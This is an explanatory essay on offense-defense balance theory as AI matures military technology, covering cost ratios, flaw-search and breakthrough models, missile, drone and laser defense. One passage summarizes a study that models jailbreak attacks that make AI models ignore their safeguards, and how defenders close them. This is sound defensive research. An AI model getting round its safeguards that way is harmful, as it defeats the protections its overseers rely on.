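# Offense and defense as AI brings military technology to maturity

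## What the offense-defense balance measures, and what mature technology means

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, compares how much an attacker must spend to reach a stated objective with how much the defender must spend to prevent it. Political scientists took it up in the 1970s to explain why wars were more frequent in some eras than in others. Their central prediction was that war becomes more likely as attacking becomes cheaper relative to defending. Researchers have since applied the idea to computer networks, biological weapons and other fields far from the land battles those political scientists had in mind.

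If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) takes over scientific research and does it far better than people, rival powers may in time develop nearly every weapon and defense that the laws of physics allow. A superintelligent power is a state, faction or AI system that relies on AI far more capable than people for its planning and research. If two such powers had the same technology and roughly equal resources, an attacker might win easily, or neither might be able to gain by attacking. Writers since the 1980s have argued for both outcomes, often meaning different things by "advantage".

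### A ratio of costs

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when offense has the advantage, meaning it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. When defense has the advantage, states can arm without frightening each other much.

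"Easier" is vague, and the literature soon measured it in terms of cost. Jervis had already asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces capable of attack. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

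*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes the standard worked example from a 1995 article by Sean Lynn-Jones. If a defender spends $1 million on its forces and an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat them, the balance is 3:1 in favor of defense. If both sides have $1 million, the attack fails by a wide margin. If the attacker has $4 million, it wins, even though the balance still favors defense. The ratio measures how much an attacker has to outspend a defender to win, and does not predict who will win a war.

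If the ratio is the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, a value above 1 means that attacking costs more than defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's spending by the attacker's, so in their figures a larger number means an easier attack.

They also identify two assumptions in the $3 million example. The first is that the ratio stays constant however much both sides spend, so $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. The second is that victory is certain above the threshold and impossible below it. Neither assumption suits an attempt to disrupt a country's infrastructure by hacking, which may partly succeed. They instead use a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success based on what each side invests.

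Garfinkel and Dafoe allow cost to be measured in dollars, in military capability (such as the number of armored divisions), or in the welfare that each side gives up by arming. Dollars are the easiest to count, but they may be a poor measure between two powers whose factories run without people, where energy, raw material and time would be scarce.

### Why there are many balances

Any such ratio applies to only one objective. Seizing territory is demanding because the attacker has to defeat the defending forces and then hold the land, preferably in usable condition. Destroying the same territory is easier because it requires no occupation, and disabling a power grid for a week is easier still. An attacker trying to steal a secret needs to reach only one copy, while the defender has to guard them all. The ratio can also change with how much territory the defender tries to hold. A small country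 might hold half its land at 3:1 but do no better than 1:1 across all of it, because its forces would be spread too thin.

Whether nuclear weapons favor offense or defense depends on the attacker's objective. Lynn-Jones reports in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001) that most scholars who use the concept of an offense-defense balance say nuclear weapons shifted it toward defense. They reason that a state that conquers a nuclear-armed rival is likely to be destroyed in return, so conquest is not worthwhile. But if the objective is to wreck the rival's cities, the same weapons make attack very easy.

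The balance also depends on which countries are involved. Mountains, rivers and oceans make invasion harder between some pairs of countries but not others. Scholars disagree about how many such factors the definition should include. Lynn-Jones compares several versions. The narrowest counts only technology and gives the whole international system a single value at any one time. The broadest, by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, adds military doctrine, the placement of troops, geography, the popularity of governments, alliances and the behavior of neutral states. Van Evera's version explains more wars, but it includes so many factors that other scholars may be unable to reproduce its scores. One critic, Richard Betts, called it a "gross megavariable".

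Lynn-Jones concluded that scholars should stop trying to define *the* balance and accept that they have several theories. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The dispute remains unresolved, and Blagden (2021) still begins *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* by asking whether there is a meaningful balance of technological, geographical and human factors at all. Narrowing the question to one kind of conflict does little to settle it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the literature on hacking, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do.

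### Striking first is a separate matter

Besides cost, Jervis considered whether, given the forces each side already has, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. First-strike advantage is what a side gains by attacking before the other does. Glaser and Kaufmann proposed treating it as a separate concept from the offense-defense balance, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them.

The offense-defense balance is worth separating from the incentive to move first, because the two can point in opposite directions. A line of trenches might cost an attacker three dollars to break through for every dollar the defender spends, provided that the defending troops are in it. If those troops sleep in barracks some miles to the rear, an attacker who moves at dawn may get through for a tenth of the cost. The attacker then has a very strong incentive to move first, even though the balance favors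 defense.

They also cause different kinds of harm. The cost ratio mainly drives arms races. At 3:1, if one side adds $3 million of attacking forces, the other can restore its security with $1 million. If the first side treats that $1 million as a new threat, it can respond with only about $333,000. Each later reply is also a third the size of the last, so total spending by both sides levels off at $4.5 million. This example puts numbers to Jervis's argument for a stable equilibrium. At 1:2, where attack costs half as much as defense, each reply is twice the size of the last and the race has no natural end.

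Belief in a first-strike advantage can turn a crisis into war. According to Jervis, the European powers of 1914 believed that whichever army moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilization, and each knew that the others believed it. They were wrong, since trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but the belief still hurried them into war. They felt no such pressure at sea, because they understood that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in harbor. Each navy therefore prepared to defend itself.

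### When either side may attack

A single ratio takes for granted that one party is the attacker. Between rivals, either may be, and then there are two ratios to consider. Say that power A must spend 3 for every 1 that B spends if A is to conquer B. In the other direction B has it much easier, because A's territory is exposed and B has built its forces for attack: B spends 1 for every 6 that A spends on defense. The compound offense-defense balance multiplies the two:

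3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The result is below 1, so the relationship as a whole favors attack, even though A's own prospects as an attacker look poor. Rearranging the terms shows why multiplying the ratios makes sense. The product equals A's cost of attacking divided by A's cost of defending, times the same fraction for B. In this example A would pay 3 to attack and 6 to defend, so A has a reason to attack first despite the bad odds. If A fortifies itself until B's ratio rises from 1:6 to 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1 and A no longer has that reason to attack first.

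A compound figure below 1 guarantees only that at least one of the two sides finds attack cheaper than defense, not that both do. Suppose B's attack on A takes place on ten times the scale, with B spending 10 and A spending 60 to stop it. The ratio is still 1:6 and the product is still 1/2. A now has an even stronger motive to attack, since it would spend 3 to attack and 60 to defend. But B would spend 10 to attack and only 1 to defend, so it would do better not to attack.

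### Technological maturity

Technological maturity is the condition in which nearly every useful capability that physical law permits has been developed. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the entry *Technological completion conjecture*, he hypothesized that humanity or its successors will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological work does not stop.

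This is a conjecture, and it holds only if research continues, which a war could prevent. It also has no timetable. AI might turn a very long wait into a short one if cheap machines could replace nearly all human research labor and then design better machines.

Maturity concerns what a power knows how to do, which may be more than it has done. A power may have the best possible method for finding software flaws but not yet have used it on a program it installed this morning. It may know how to build the best possible interceptor but own very few. Spending and the ratio therefore still matter at maturity.

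Maturity makes the offense-defense balance easier to use as a concept in one respect. The narrow, technology-only definition assumes that all states have access to the same inventions. Lynn-Jones granted that this simplifies the real world, where governments misread new weapons and some armies are much more skillful than others. Between two superintelligent powers at maturity, the simplification is nearly true by definition.

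### What "equal" assumes

Two such powers are equal if they know the same designs, have comparable supplies of energy, material and factories, and plan equally well, and if neither has a head start in deploying its weapons. Under those conditions, the most natural measure of the offense-defense balance is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe take this measure from Van Evera. Jervis thought that aggression becomes next to impossible when defense has a large enough advantage and states are roughly equal in size.

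Equal powers can still be in different positions. One may have its industry packed into a single region while the other has spread it out, or only one may depend on crops and clean air. If their positions are the same, the two directional ratios are equal, and the compound balance is that ratio squared. For example, a ratio of 3:1 both ways gives 9:1. One ratio is then enough to tell whether attack is cheaper than defense. Otherwise, each direction has to be worked out separately, even though the two powers have equal technology.

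### The balance at maturity and the balance on the way

Lynn-Jones describes two ways technology shifts the balance. An invention can make a strategy cheaper, as cannons did for attacks on castles. Cheaper production can also lower the price of an existing weapon. If tanks favor the attacker, cheaper tanks favor the attacker more. At maturity both processes are nearly over, because no new classes of weapon remain to be invented and manufacturing costs are near their minimum. The balance for a given objective and a given pair of powers should therefore stop changing sharply.

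Before military technology matures, the offense-defense balance can swing widely, and a power that would be safe at maturity may not survive to reach it. An attack may be ready years before the defense that defeats it. If one side is ahead and expects its rival to catch up, it has a reason to act during its lead, whatever the balance will be later. A defense can also look secure for decades and then fail against something that only mature technology makes possible. A claim about one period is therefore weak evidence about the other, yet writers on AI and war often switch between the two without saying so.

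### What a direct measurement would take

Lynn-Jones sketched a way to measure the balance for conventional forces. Each year the United States Army would stage mock battles at its National Training Center in California. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on any weapons and troops at current prices. The attacking commander's budget would grow over repeated battles until the attacker won an agreed share of the time, perhaps 70 or 90 percent. The balance for that year would be the attacker's final budget compared with the defender's. This scheme leaves out nuclear weapons and holds skill and terrain constant, and Lynn-Jones doubted that anyone could measure the real balance precisely.

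Nobody can stage that exercise with weapons that do not yet exist and whose prices are unknown. The available evidence is all indirect: mathematical models, combat and historical records, tests of AI on real software, engineering arguments about machines not yet built, and calculations from physics. The models' results depend on their assumptions, and the records and tests come from immature technology. Engineering and physics can set limits on what is possible, but they cannot show how two capable opponents would use the technology against each other.

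## Mathematical models of rising investment

When two rivals both double their spending on attack and defense, the ratio between their budgets stays the same, but attacks may still become easier or harder. For example, a wall along half of a border does little good because the attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much to the defender. AI will probably multiply what both sides can put into a conflict, so it matters who gains when their investments grow together.

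Garfinkel and Dafoe studied the effect of rising investment with two simple models, one of hackers searching for software flaws and one of an army trying to break through a defended line. In each model, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

### Two ways to measure the balance

Both models are contest success functions. If A is the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and S some measure of success, such as territory captured or computers broken into, then

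E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the success the attacker can expect on average. The function F stands for everything else that affects the outcome, including terrain and the kinds of weapon available.

Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two metrics from this function. "Ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment, D, divided by the smallest attacker's investment, A, that achieves a given level of success. "Success-from-a-ratio" is the level of success the attacker can expect at a given ratio of the two investments. For two powers that invest equally, it is F(D, D). A higher value of either metric means an easier attack, and both can change as D grows.

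France's Maginot Line shows why the level of spending matters. The fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

### Searching for software flaws

A zero day is a software flaw that an attacker knows and the defender does not. Suppose the defender's software contains N flaws and no new ones appear. Each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left, and the two sides search independently. The attacker then finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A or N, whichever is smaller. The share of all flaws that the defender has missed is (N − min(N, D))/N. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of zero days:

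E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table applies this formula to software with 10 flaws.

| Defender's effort | Zero days if the attacker's effort is equal | Zero days if the attacker's effort is double | Attacker's effort needed to expect one zero day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | No amount is enough |

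At low effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. With equal effort, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Once the defender has found every flaw (D = N), the attacker gets nothing, even with a hundred times the defender's effort. The last column shows that the effort the attacker needs per zero day rises quickly as D approaches N. It doubles when the defender goes from 8 units of effort to 9.

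The model also accounts for a 2005 argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that pointed the other way. Rescorla claimed that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find and fix, so defensive searching achieves little. If a program has 1,000 flaws and the defender has fixed 20, an attacker's next find has only a 2 percent chance of being one of those 20. The argument holds at that level of effort, but it fails once the defender can find and fix 900, because the chance is then 90 percent.

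### Breaking through a defended line

In the second model, a defender spreads its troops along a front with N points where the attacker might strike. The attacker chooses where to concentrate, and the defender cannot predict the choice. B is the local superiority the attacker needs to break through, which is 3:1 by a traditional rule of thumb. M is the largest force that can usefully fit at one point before its units get in each other's way. The attacker's success is the size of the force that gets through.

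The defender's best plan is to spread its troops evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker's is to fill one point up to M, then another, until it runs out of troops. The expected breakthrough is the sum over all points, from i = 1 to N, of

max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)), where aᵢ = max(0, min(M, A − M(i − 1)))

Here aᵢ is the attacking force at point i. The attacker loses B units for every defending unit in its way, and whatever remains gets through.

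Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with an example in which there are 10 points to defend, the attacker needs a 2:1 superiority, and neither side can concentrate a force of more than 1 at any point. If each side has a total force of 1, the defender spreads its force evenly and has 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends its whole force to one point, loses 0.2, and gets the remaining 0.8 through. When both sides have a force of 2, 3, 4 or 5, the amount that gets through is 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 or 0, respectively.

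At a force of 5, the defender has 0.5 at every point. To break through, the attacker would need 1.0, the most it can fit at one point, so a larger attacking army makes no difference. The defender is safe with half the troops the front could hold. More generally, the defender becomes safe at D = N × M/B. If the attacker needed 3:1 superiority, a third of the troops the front could hold would be enough.

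The result depends heavily on M. If a technology lets the attacker concentrate more force at one point without crowding, for example by firing from hundreds of kilometers away, then M rises and the defender needs more troops to be safe. The model also leaves out reinforcements, differences between points on the front, and realistic rates of loss. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these simplifications in an appendix and found that the basic mechanism still held. A much more complex 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, produced the same pattern. This agreement shows that the mechanism does not depend on one set of equations, but it does not test the mechanism against real battles.

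The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the model reasonably well. Allied deception forced the Germans to spread their troops over many possible landing sites, so the Allies could outnumber them on the chosen beaches. Congestion on Sword Beach suggests that the Allies were near the maximum useful concentration of troops. If both sides had had far larger forces, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more easily, while the Allies could not have fit many more troops onto the beaches.

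### Four conditions for the pattern

Both models use the same mechanism. Each side covers some of the attack surface, which is the full set of routes an attacker could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together sufficient, but not necessary, for offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Local defense superiority means that an attack achieves almost nothing at a point the defender has fully covered. For example, a patched flaw is useless to a hacker. If this condition fails, an attacker can win even where the defender has done everything possible, and more spending on defense may never make the defender safe.

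Defensive saturation means that, above some level of investment, the defender fully covers every route of attack. It does not occur if routes multiply faster than the defender can cover them, or if defenses interfere with one another when packed closely. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense can reach saturation, because large numbers of interceptors would get in each other's way. Without saturation, more investment by both sides may keep helping the attacker indefinitely.

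Gap exploitation means that, at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender at one or more points. The early phase that favors offense depends on this advantage. If the defender could always see where the attacker was massing and match the buildup in time, there might be no such phase, and defense would hold at every level of spending.

The last condition, aggregative success, requires that the attack as a whole fail if it fails at every point and achieve something if it succeeds at any point. A target with several layers of protection may not meet the second requirement, because one breach gains the attacker little. The early offensive phase may then shrink or disappear. The first requirement can fail when there are very many points. A one-in-a-million chance of success at each point is negligible, but across a million independent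 points it gives the attacker about a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

### Plugging holes and watching them

Finding a weakness helps the defender only if the defender can fix or guard it. A patch closes a software flaw permanently, but a mountain pass, or an old industrial controller that nobody can take offline for repairs, needs guarding for as long as it exists. The defender may know about all the weaknesses that need guarding and still have enough guards for only a few.

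Suppose there are 10 holes and the defender can watch only 4 of them, however many it finds. Up to an effort of 4 on each side, the results are the same as in the software model. Beyond that, the attacker keeps finding more holes, and 6 of the 10 remain unwatched. Equal efforts of 5, 8 and 10 give the attacker 3, 4.8 and 6 usable holes, compared with 2.5, 1.6 and 0 if the defender could plug every hole it found. Because the attacker's total keeps rising, this model has no phase in which more investment by both sides favors defense.

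Better search technology can therefore have opposite effects in two systems with the same number of weaknesses. It eventually helps the defender if repair is cheap and permanent, but it helps the attacker if every weakness needs a permanent guard, unless the supply of guards also grows. Automation could supply many more guards, so the number of weaknesses a defender can guard may depend on how cheap machines become.

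### Relaxing the assumptions about software

In the software model, the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. If both sides instead used identical tools that found flaws in the same order, an attacker who spent no more than the defender would get no zero days at any level of effort, because the defender would already have found every flaw the attacker found. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise conclude that more correlation favors the defender, and suggest that highly optimized tools may find more of the same flaws than human searchers do. This could matter a great deal between two powers at technological maturity, which would know the same search methods. The attacker would still have a reason to search in unusual places, because only flaws that the defender has missed are useful to it.

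The model also assumes that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. If each unit of effort instead turns up one of the 10 flaws at random, including flaws the searcher already knows, equal efforts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 leave the attacker with about 2.3, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1 zero days on average. The average still declines but never reaches zero, which may be important for a target that a single flaw could destroy.

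The most serious simplification is that the conflict lasts one round, with a fixed stock of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not studied this in depth. They also said that defenders would have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. Real software changes constantly, and two papers from 2026 model what happens when the attack surface changes with it.

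### When new weaknesses keep appearing

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards. It assumes that each open weakness has at least a fixed chance ε of being discovered in each round, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them. If there are N weaknesses, the defender eventually closes all of them with probability 1, taking at most N/ε rounds on average. This result is a form of defensive saturation, and its proof has been checked by computer.

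The time needed to close every weakness depends on how many each repair closes. If each round tests one of 1,000 weaknesses at random and repairs only that one, closing them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the weaknesses fall into 10 equal families and each repair closes a whole family, the average is about 29 rounds. A defender who fixes underlying causes can therefore close all the weaknesses in a system that has too many to fix one at a time.

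The result is weaker if the attack surface grows forever. The defender eventually closes each weakness, but there may be no moment when all of them are closed. For example, if one new weakness appears every day and each takes a week to fix, then after the first few days an attacker can always find several open.

Majumdar and Chavan also ask when an attacker would give up. In their game the defender first commits to a rate of finding weaknesses, m, and a rate of repairing the damage after a break-in, μ. The attacker sees both and decides how hard to search. It does not search at all if

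m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is the value of a working break-in per unit of time, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is the cost of each unit of search. In their main numerical example the right-hand side is 4. If both of the defender's rates are 1, the attacker gets in half the time, and if both are 2, it does not try.

Under the formula, AI could favor defense even while the surface stays open. If AI makes the attacker's searching ten times as productive and the defender ten times as fast at both finding and repairing, the left side of the inequality grows a hundredfold and the right side only tenfold. But if AI also makes each unit of the attacker's search ten times cheaper, both sides grow a hundredfold and the balance stays the same. Deterrence may also cost the defender more than it is worth. In the same example, the defender does best to accept some break-ins unless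 either finding or repairing is cheap enough.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) reach a less reassuring result in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. In their model, new flaws appear at random, the defender takes time to discover each one, and discovered flaws wait in a queue for repair. Each attacker exploiting a flaw draws in others. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of attackers is lower than both the defender's discovery rate and its spare repair capacity, which is its repair capacity minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. If either is too low, a few flaws stay open unusually long and attract so many attacks that the average becomes infinite.

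Cosandal and colleagues found that improving attack and defense by the same factor can push a safe system over this boundary. This can happen partly because the growth rate of attackers is the rate at which they arrive minus the rate at which they finish and leave. Suppose those rates are 3 and 2, so growth is 1, and the defender's discovery rate is 2. If AI doubles arrivals to 6 and discovery to 4 but departures stay at 2, growth rises to 4 and the defender is no longer ahead. Doubling every rate in the model, including departures and the arrival of new flaws, would only make everything happen twice as fast. The effect of equal improvement therefore depends on which parts of attack and defense AI speeds up.

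This model fits a crowd of criminals better than a contest between two states. Its average is infinite because attackers recruit one another without limit, and the average stays finite in a second version where their interest fades. The model's result about bottlenecks applies more widely. A power that can find every flaw in its systems but installs repairs slowly is still exposed. If the discovery and repair rates must add up to a fixed total, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity.

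### When attackers adapt to the defense

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models investment in AI without assuming a fixed list of flaws. The attacker's investment makes attacks stronger, and it makes the defender's tools less effective because the attacker learns to evade them. This second benefit grows as the defender spends more, since there is more defense to undermine. Under certain assumptions, the two sides' spending still settles at a single stable level instead of rising forever.

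This model can produce the opposite of offensive-then-defensive scaling. When the odds of a break-in without AI are even, the formula for the probability of a break-in reduces to

h / (h + 1 + k × d)

where h is the strength of the attack, d is the defender's investment, and k is how much each unit of that investment is worth. As an example, let h = √(1 + 2a) and k = 4/(1 + a), where a is the attacker's investment. If both sides invest equally, the probability is 50 percent at zero investment and 37 percent at 1. It is back to about 50 percent at 10, and reaches 74 percent at 100. Equal growth helps the defender first and the attacker later.

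The order reverses because Bono assumes that the attacker never runs out of ways to improve, while the defender's tools keep losing value. That assumption is doubtful at technological maturity, when both sides would know nearly every method of evasion and a defender could build its tools with those methods in mind. It is more plausible during the period of rapid invention before maturity.

Bono's main result concerns defenders with many systems to protect. It uses a ratio that compares how much an extra unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a break-in with how much an extra unit of the defender's AI lowers it. Suppose the defender has a fixed capacity to analyze warning signs and must divide it among N systems. Before either side has invested in AI, the ratio is

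R = αN / (E × (1 + γ(N − 1)))

where α is the strength of the attacker's AI and E the strength of the defender's, including its analysis capacity. The term γ measures how much a warning from one system helps to protect the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). With 10 systems, α = 1 and E = 2, the ratio is 5 if γ is 0, which strongly favors the attacker. It is about 0.9 if γ is 0.5, and 0.5 if γ is 1. When warnings are fully shared, N cancels out of the formula and extra systems no longer help the attacker.

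This supports part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning, since a defender with a large attack surface need not lose if its protection covers many points at once. But in Bono's model the chance of a break-in never falls to zero, so the defender can gain the advantage without reaching saturation. The pattern of offensive-then-defensive scaling therefore seems well founded where weaknesses are finite and repairs are permanent, and much less certain otherwise.

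### Why AI acts mainly through quantity

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can shift the offense-defense balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computer networks did. It can change the contest success function of an existing form, as machine guns did for infantry attacks. It can also change how much each side invests without changing that function. Scholars have mostly studied the first two, partly because earlier inventions never multiplied the number of soldiers as directly as new ones can multiply searches for software flaws.

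AI makes the third effect much larger. Running another copy of a program costs little, and the cost falls as computing gets cheaper. Robots that build other robots could similarly make physical weapons cheaper to produce. In the software model, a better tool for finding flaws has the same effect as more effort by whoever uses it. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automated searching to help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, other things being equal. They added that attackers might never get this early advantage if the tools also made the two sides' discoveries overlap more.

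Quantity matters even more at technological maturity, when new forms of conflict and new contest success functions should be rare. Two powers could still build more factories and gather more energy, so the scale of their investment would be one of the few things that could still shift the balance. Whether they pass the saturation point depends on how their resources compare with the size of what they have to protect, which also grows as they expand.

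A defender also has to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, points out that if only the attacker invests, the attacker gains the advantage. Two evenly matched powers would probably not neglect their defenses altogether, but either might fail to upgrade some old or unimportant system.

### Why a moderate offensive advantage may be the worst

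Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that making attack easier leaves everyone worse off in some cases but not all. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. Money spent on arms can't be used for anything else. If there is a war, the winner takes everything the loser had and no longer needs an army, while the loser gets nothing from then on.

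When defense has a large advantage, both states are well off, because a small army is enough to deter attack. As attacking becomes easier, each state needs a larger army to keep the peace, so welfare falls, and eventually peace breaks down. Wars consume the most resources when they begin near the point of neutrality, where a state is equally likely to win whether it attacks or defends. Extra arms do most to change the outcome there, so both states commit a larger share of their resources than in other wars. Wars also tend to drag on through many inconclusive operations.

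If offense gains a still larger advantage, attacking first matters more and army size matters less, so states spend less on arms. Wars are also shorter and more decisive. Welfare is therefore highest when defense has a large advantage, lowest in the middle, and partly recovers when offense has a large advantage. Bressler and colleagues cite Japan's Warring States period, when for more than a century no warlord could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and military organization then made conquest practical, and unification brought over 250 years of peace.

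War can be irrational in this model even for a state certain to win. That happens when

c > v/2 + δ(t + s)

where c is the continuing cost of the war to the winner, v is the value of whatever the two states are disputing, t is the value of the loser's territory, s is the arms spending the winner would save, and δ is the weight it gives to the future. Nuclear weapons may deter war by raising c, whatever they do to the chance of winning.

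The argument needs care when applied to superintelligent powers. The attacker in this model is whichever side strikes first, so the model's "offensive advantage" includes some first-strike advantage. Welfare is also averaged over winning and losing, so a quick war may look acceptable even if it would end one of the two societies.

Bressler and colleagues themselves stress that a large defensive advantage is best, and that leaders have often overestimated how easy it is to attack. Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 all began with expectations of a quick victory but led to years of attrition. Bressler and colleagues add that rivals who unite by agreement save the same arms spending without fighting a war.

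## Missiles, drone swarms and lasers: models and combat records

Missile defense is the main case in which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing investment by both sides to keep favoring the attacker. An interceptor can destroy only one missile and sometimes misses, so more missiles get through as attacks grow, even if the defender matches every increase. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have since produced a lot of data to compare with this reasoning, although most of it comes from governments at war.

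### The missile-defense formula

Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that defends itself with surface-to-air missiles. They take their formula from a 2009 textbook, *Combat Modeling*, by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. The attacker launches A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, spread evenly, so that D/A interceptors go after each missile. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

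Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

The term 1 − P is the chance that one interceptor misses. Raising it to the power D/A gives the chance that every interceptor fired at the same missile misses.

Suppose P is 0.8 and Q is 0.5. With one interceptor per missile, 10 missiles score 1 hit on average and 100 missiles score 10. The ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same in both cases, but the ship takes ten times as many hits in the second.

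To keep the average at one hit, the defender has to fire more interceptors at each missile as the attack grows:

| Missiles in the attack | Interceptors per missile if P = 0.6 | If P = 0.8 | If P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

These figures are slightly too low because a defender can't fire 2.4 interceptors at one missile. Firing two at some missiles and three at others would take about 2.6 on average.

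At P = 0.8, the defender needs about 1.4 more interceptors per missile when the attack is ten times larger. The total rises from about 240 interceptors against 100 missiles to about 3,900 against 1,000, or 16 times as many. Scale therefore helps the attacker, but only gradually. More reliable interceptors offset part of this advantage. Raising P from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the total needed against 1,000 missiles from about 3,900 to about 2,700.

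The formula assumes that the defender fires everything at once. If there is time to see which interceptors have hit, the defender can fire one at each of 1,000 missiles, then one at each of the 200 or so that survive, then at the remaining 40, and then at the last 8. After four rounds the ship can expect 0.8 hits, and the defender has used about 1,250 interceptors instead of 3,900. This method never uses more than 1.25 interceptors per missile on average, however large the attack. It is limited by time, because each fivefold increase in the number of missiles requires another round.

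Israel's defenses have some of this advantage because they are layered. According to The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026), Arrow 3 intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and David's Sling can engage them lower down.

The formula also assumes that interceptors succeed or fail independently of one another. If 5 percent of missiles carry something that defeats every interceptor, such as a convincing decoy, then 100 missiles will average at least 2.5 hits, no matter how many interceptors the defender buys.

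### Could a defender fill the sky?

The formula would stop applying if the defender could launch interceptors so densely that every path to the ship led to a collision. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that interceptors can reach this point, which would be defensive saturation. Interceptors packed that closely would get in each other's way and might destroy one another, and a ship can store and launch only a limited number.

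Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible when drones defend against drones. Unlike an interceptor missile, which crosses the attacker's path only once, a defensive drone can hover in place, coordinate its movements with its neighbors, and in principle destroy several attackers one after another.

Suppose a defender wants to cover a dome with a radius of 1 kilometer around a target, and each drone can guard a patch 50 meters on a side. The dome has an area of about 6.3 square kilometers, so about 2,500 drones would cover it. That number depends on the size of the dome, not the size of the attack. The attackers could still concentrate on one patch, but crowding limits how many can arrive there at once. If the drone guarding that patch and the drones next to it can destroy attackers as fast as crowding lets them arrive, a larger swarm will take longer to defeat but still won't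 get through.

This condition is hard to meet. Each drone that destroys itself in a collision leaves a hole that the defender has to fill before the next attacker arrives, and doubling the radius of the dome quadruples the number of drones needed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call eventual saturation by defensive swarms plausible but far from certain, and they expect attackers to benefit first as swarms grow. They add that the question matters less if the main defense turns out to be guns or weapons that sweep a whole area.

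In 2019, attacks by armed swarms were speculative. One scenario cited at the time had millions of cheap drones attacking an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Drone warfare has since grown enormously. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped more than 43,000 small battlefield drones that month. It also lists more than 7,000 long-range attack drones and decoys. These monthly totals cover a whole front and a whole country, so they do not show what happens when thousands of coordinated drones reach one target together.

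### Lasers and microwaves

A laser weapon destroys a target by heating one spot until the structure fails or something inside burns. It uses electricity instead of ammunition, so each shot costs very little, but it has to hold the beam on the same spot for several seconds (the dwell time). To do this, Israel's Iron Beam tracks the target with a thermal imager and corrects for turbulence in the air with adaptive optics, which are mirrors that change shape (Business Standard, *A laser dome*, 2026).

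A laser can engage only one target at a time, so the number it can destroy depends on how long targets stay within range. Suppose it has a range of 10 kilometers and needs 5 seconds per target, including the time to aim at the next one. A propeller drone flying straight at it at 180 kilometers per hour is in range for 200 seconds, long enough for the laser to destroy 40 of them. It could destroy 14 jet-powered drones flying at 500 kilometers per hour, or one missile arriving at 5,000 kilometers per hour.

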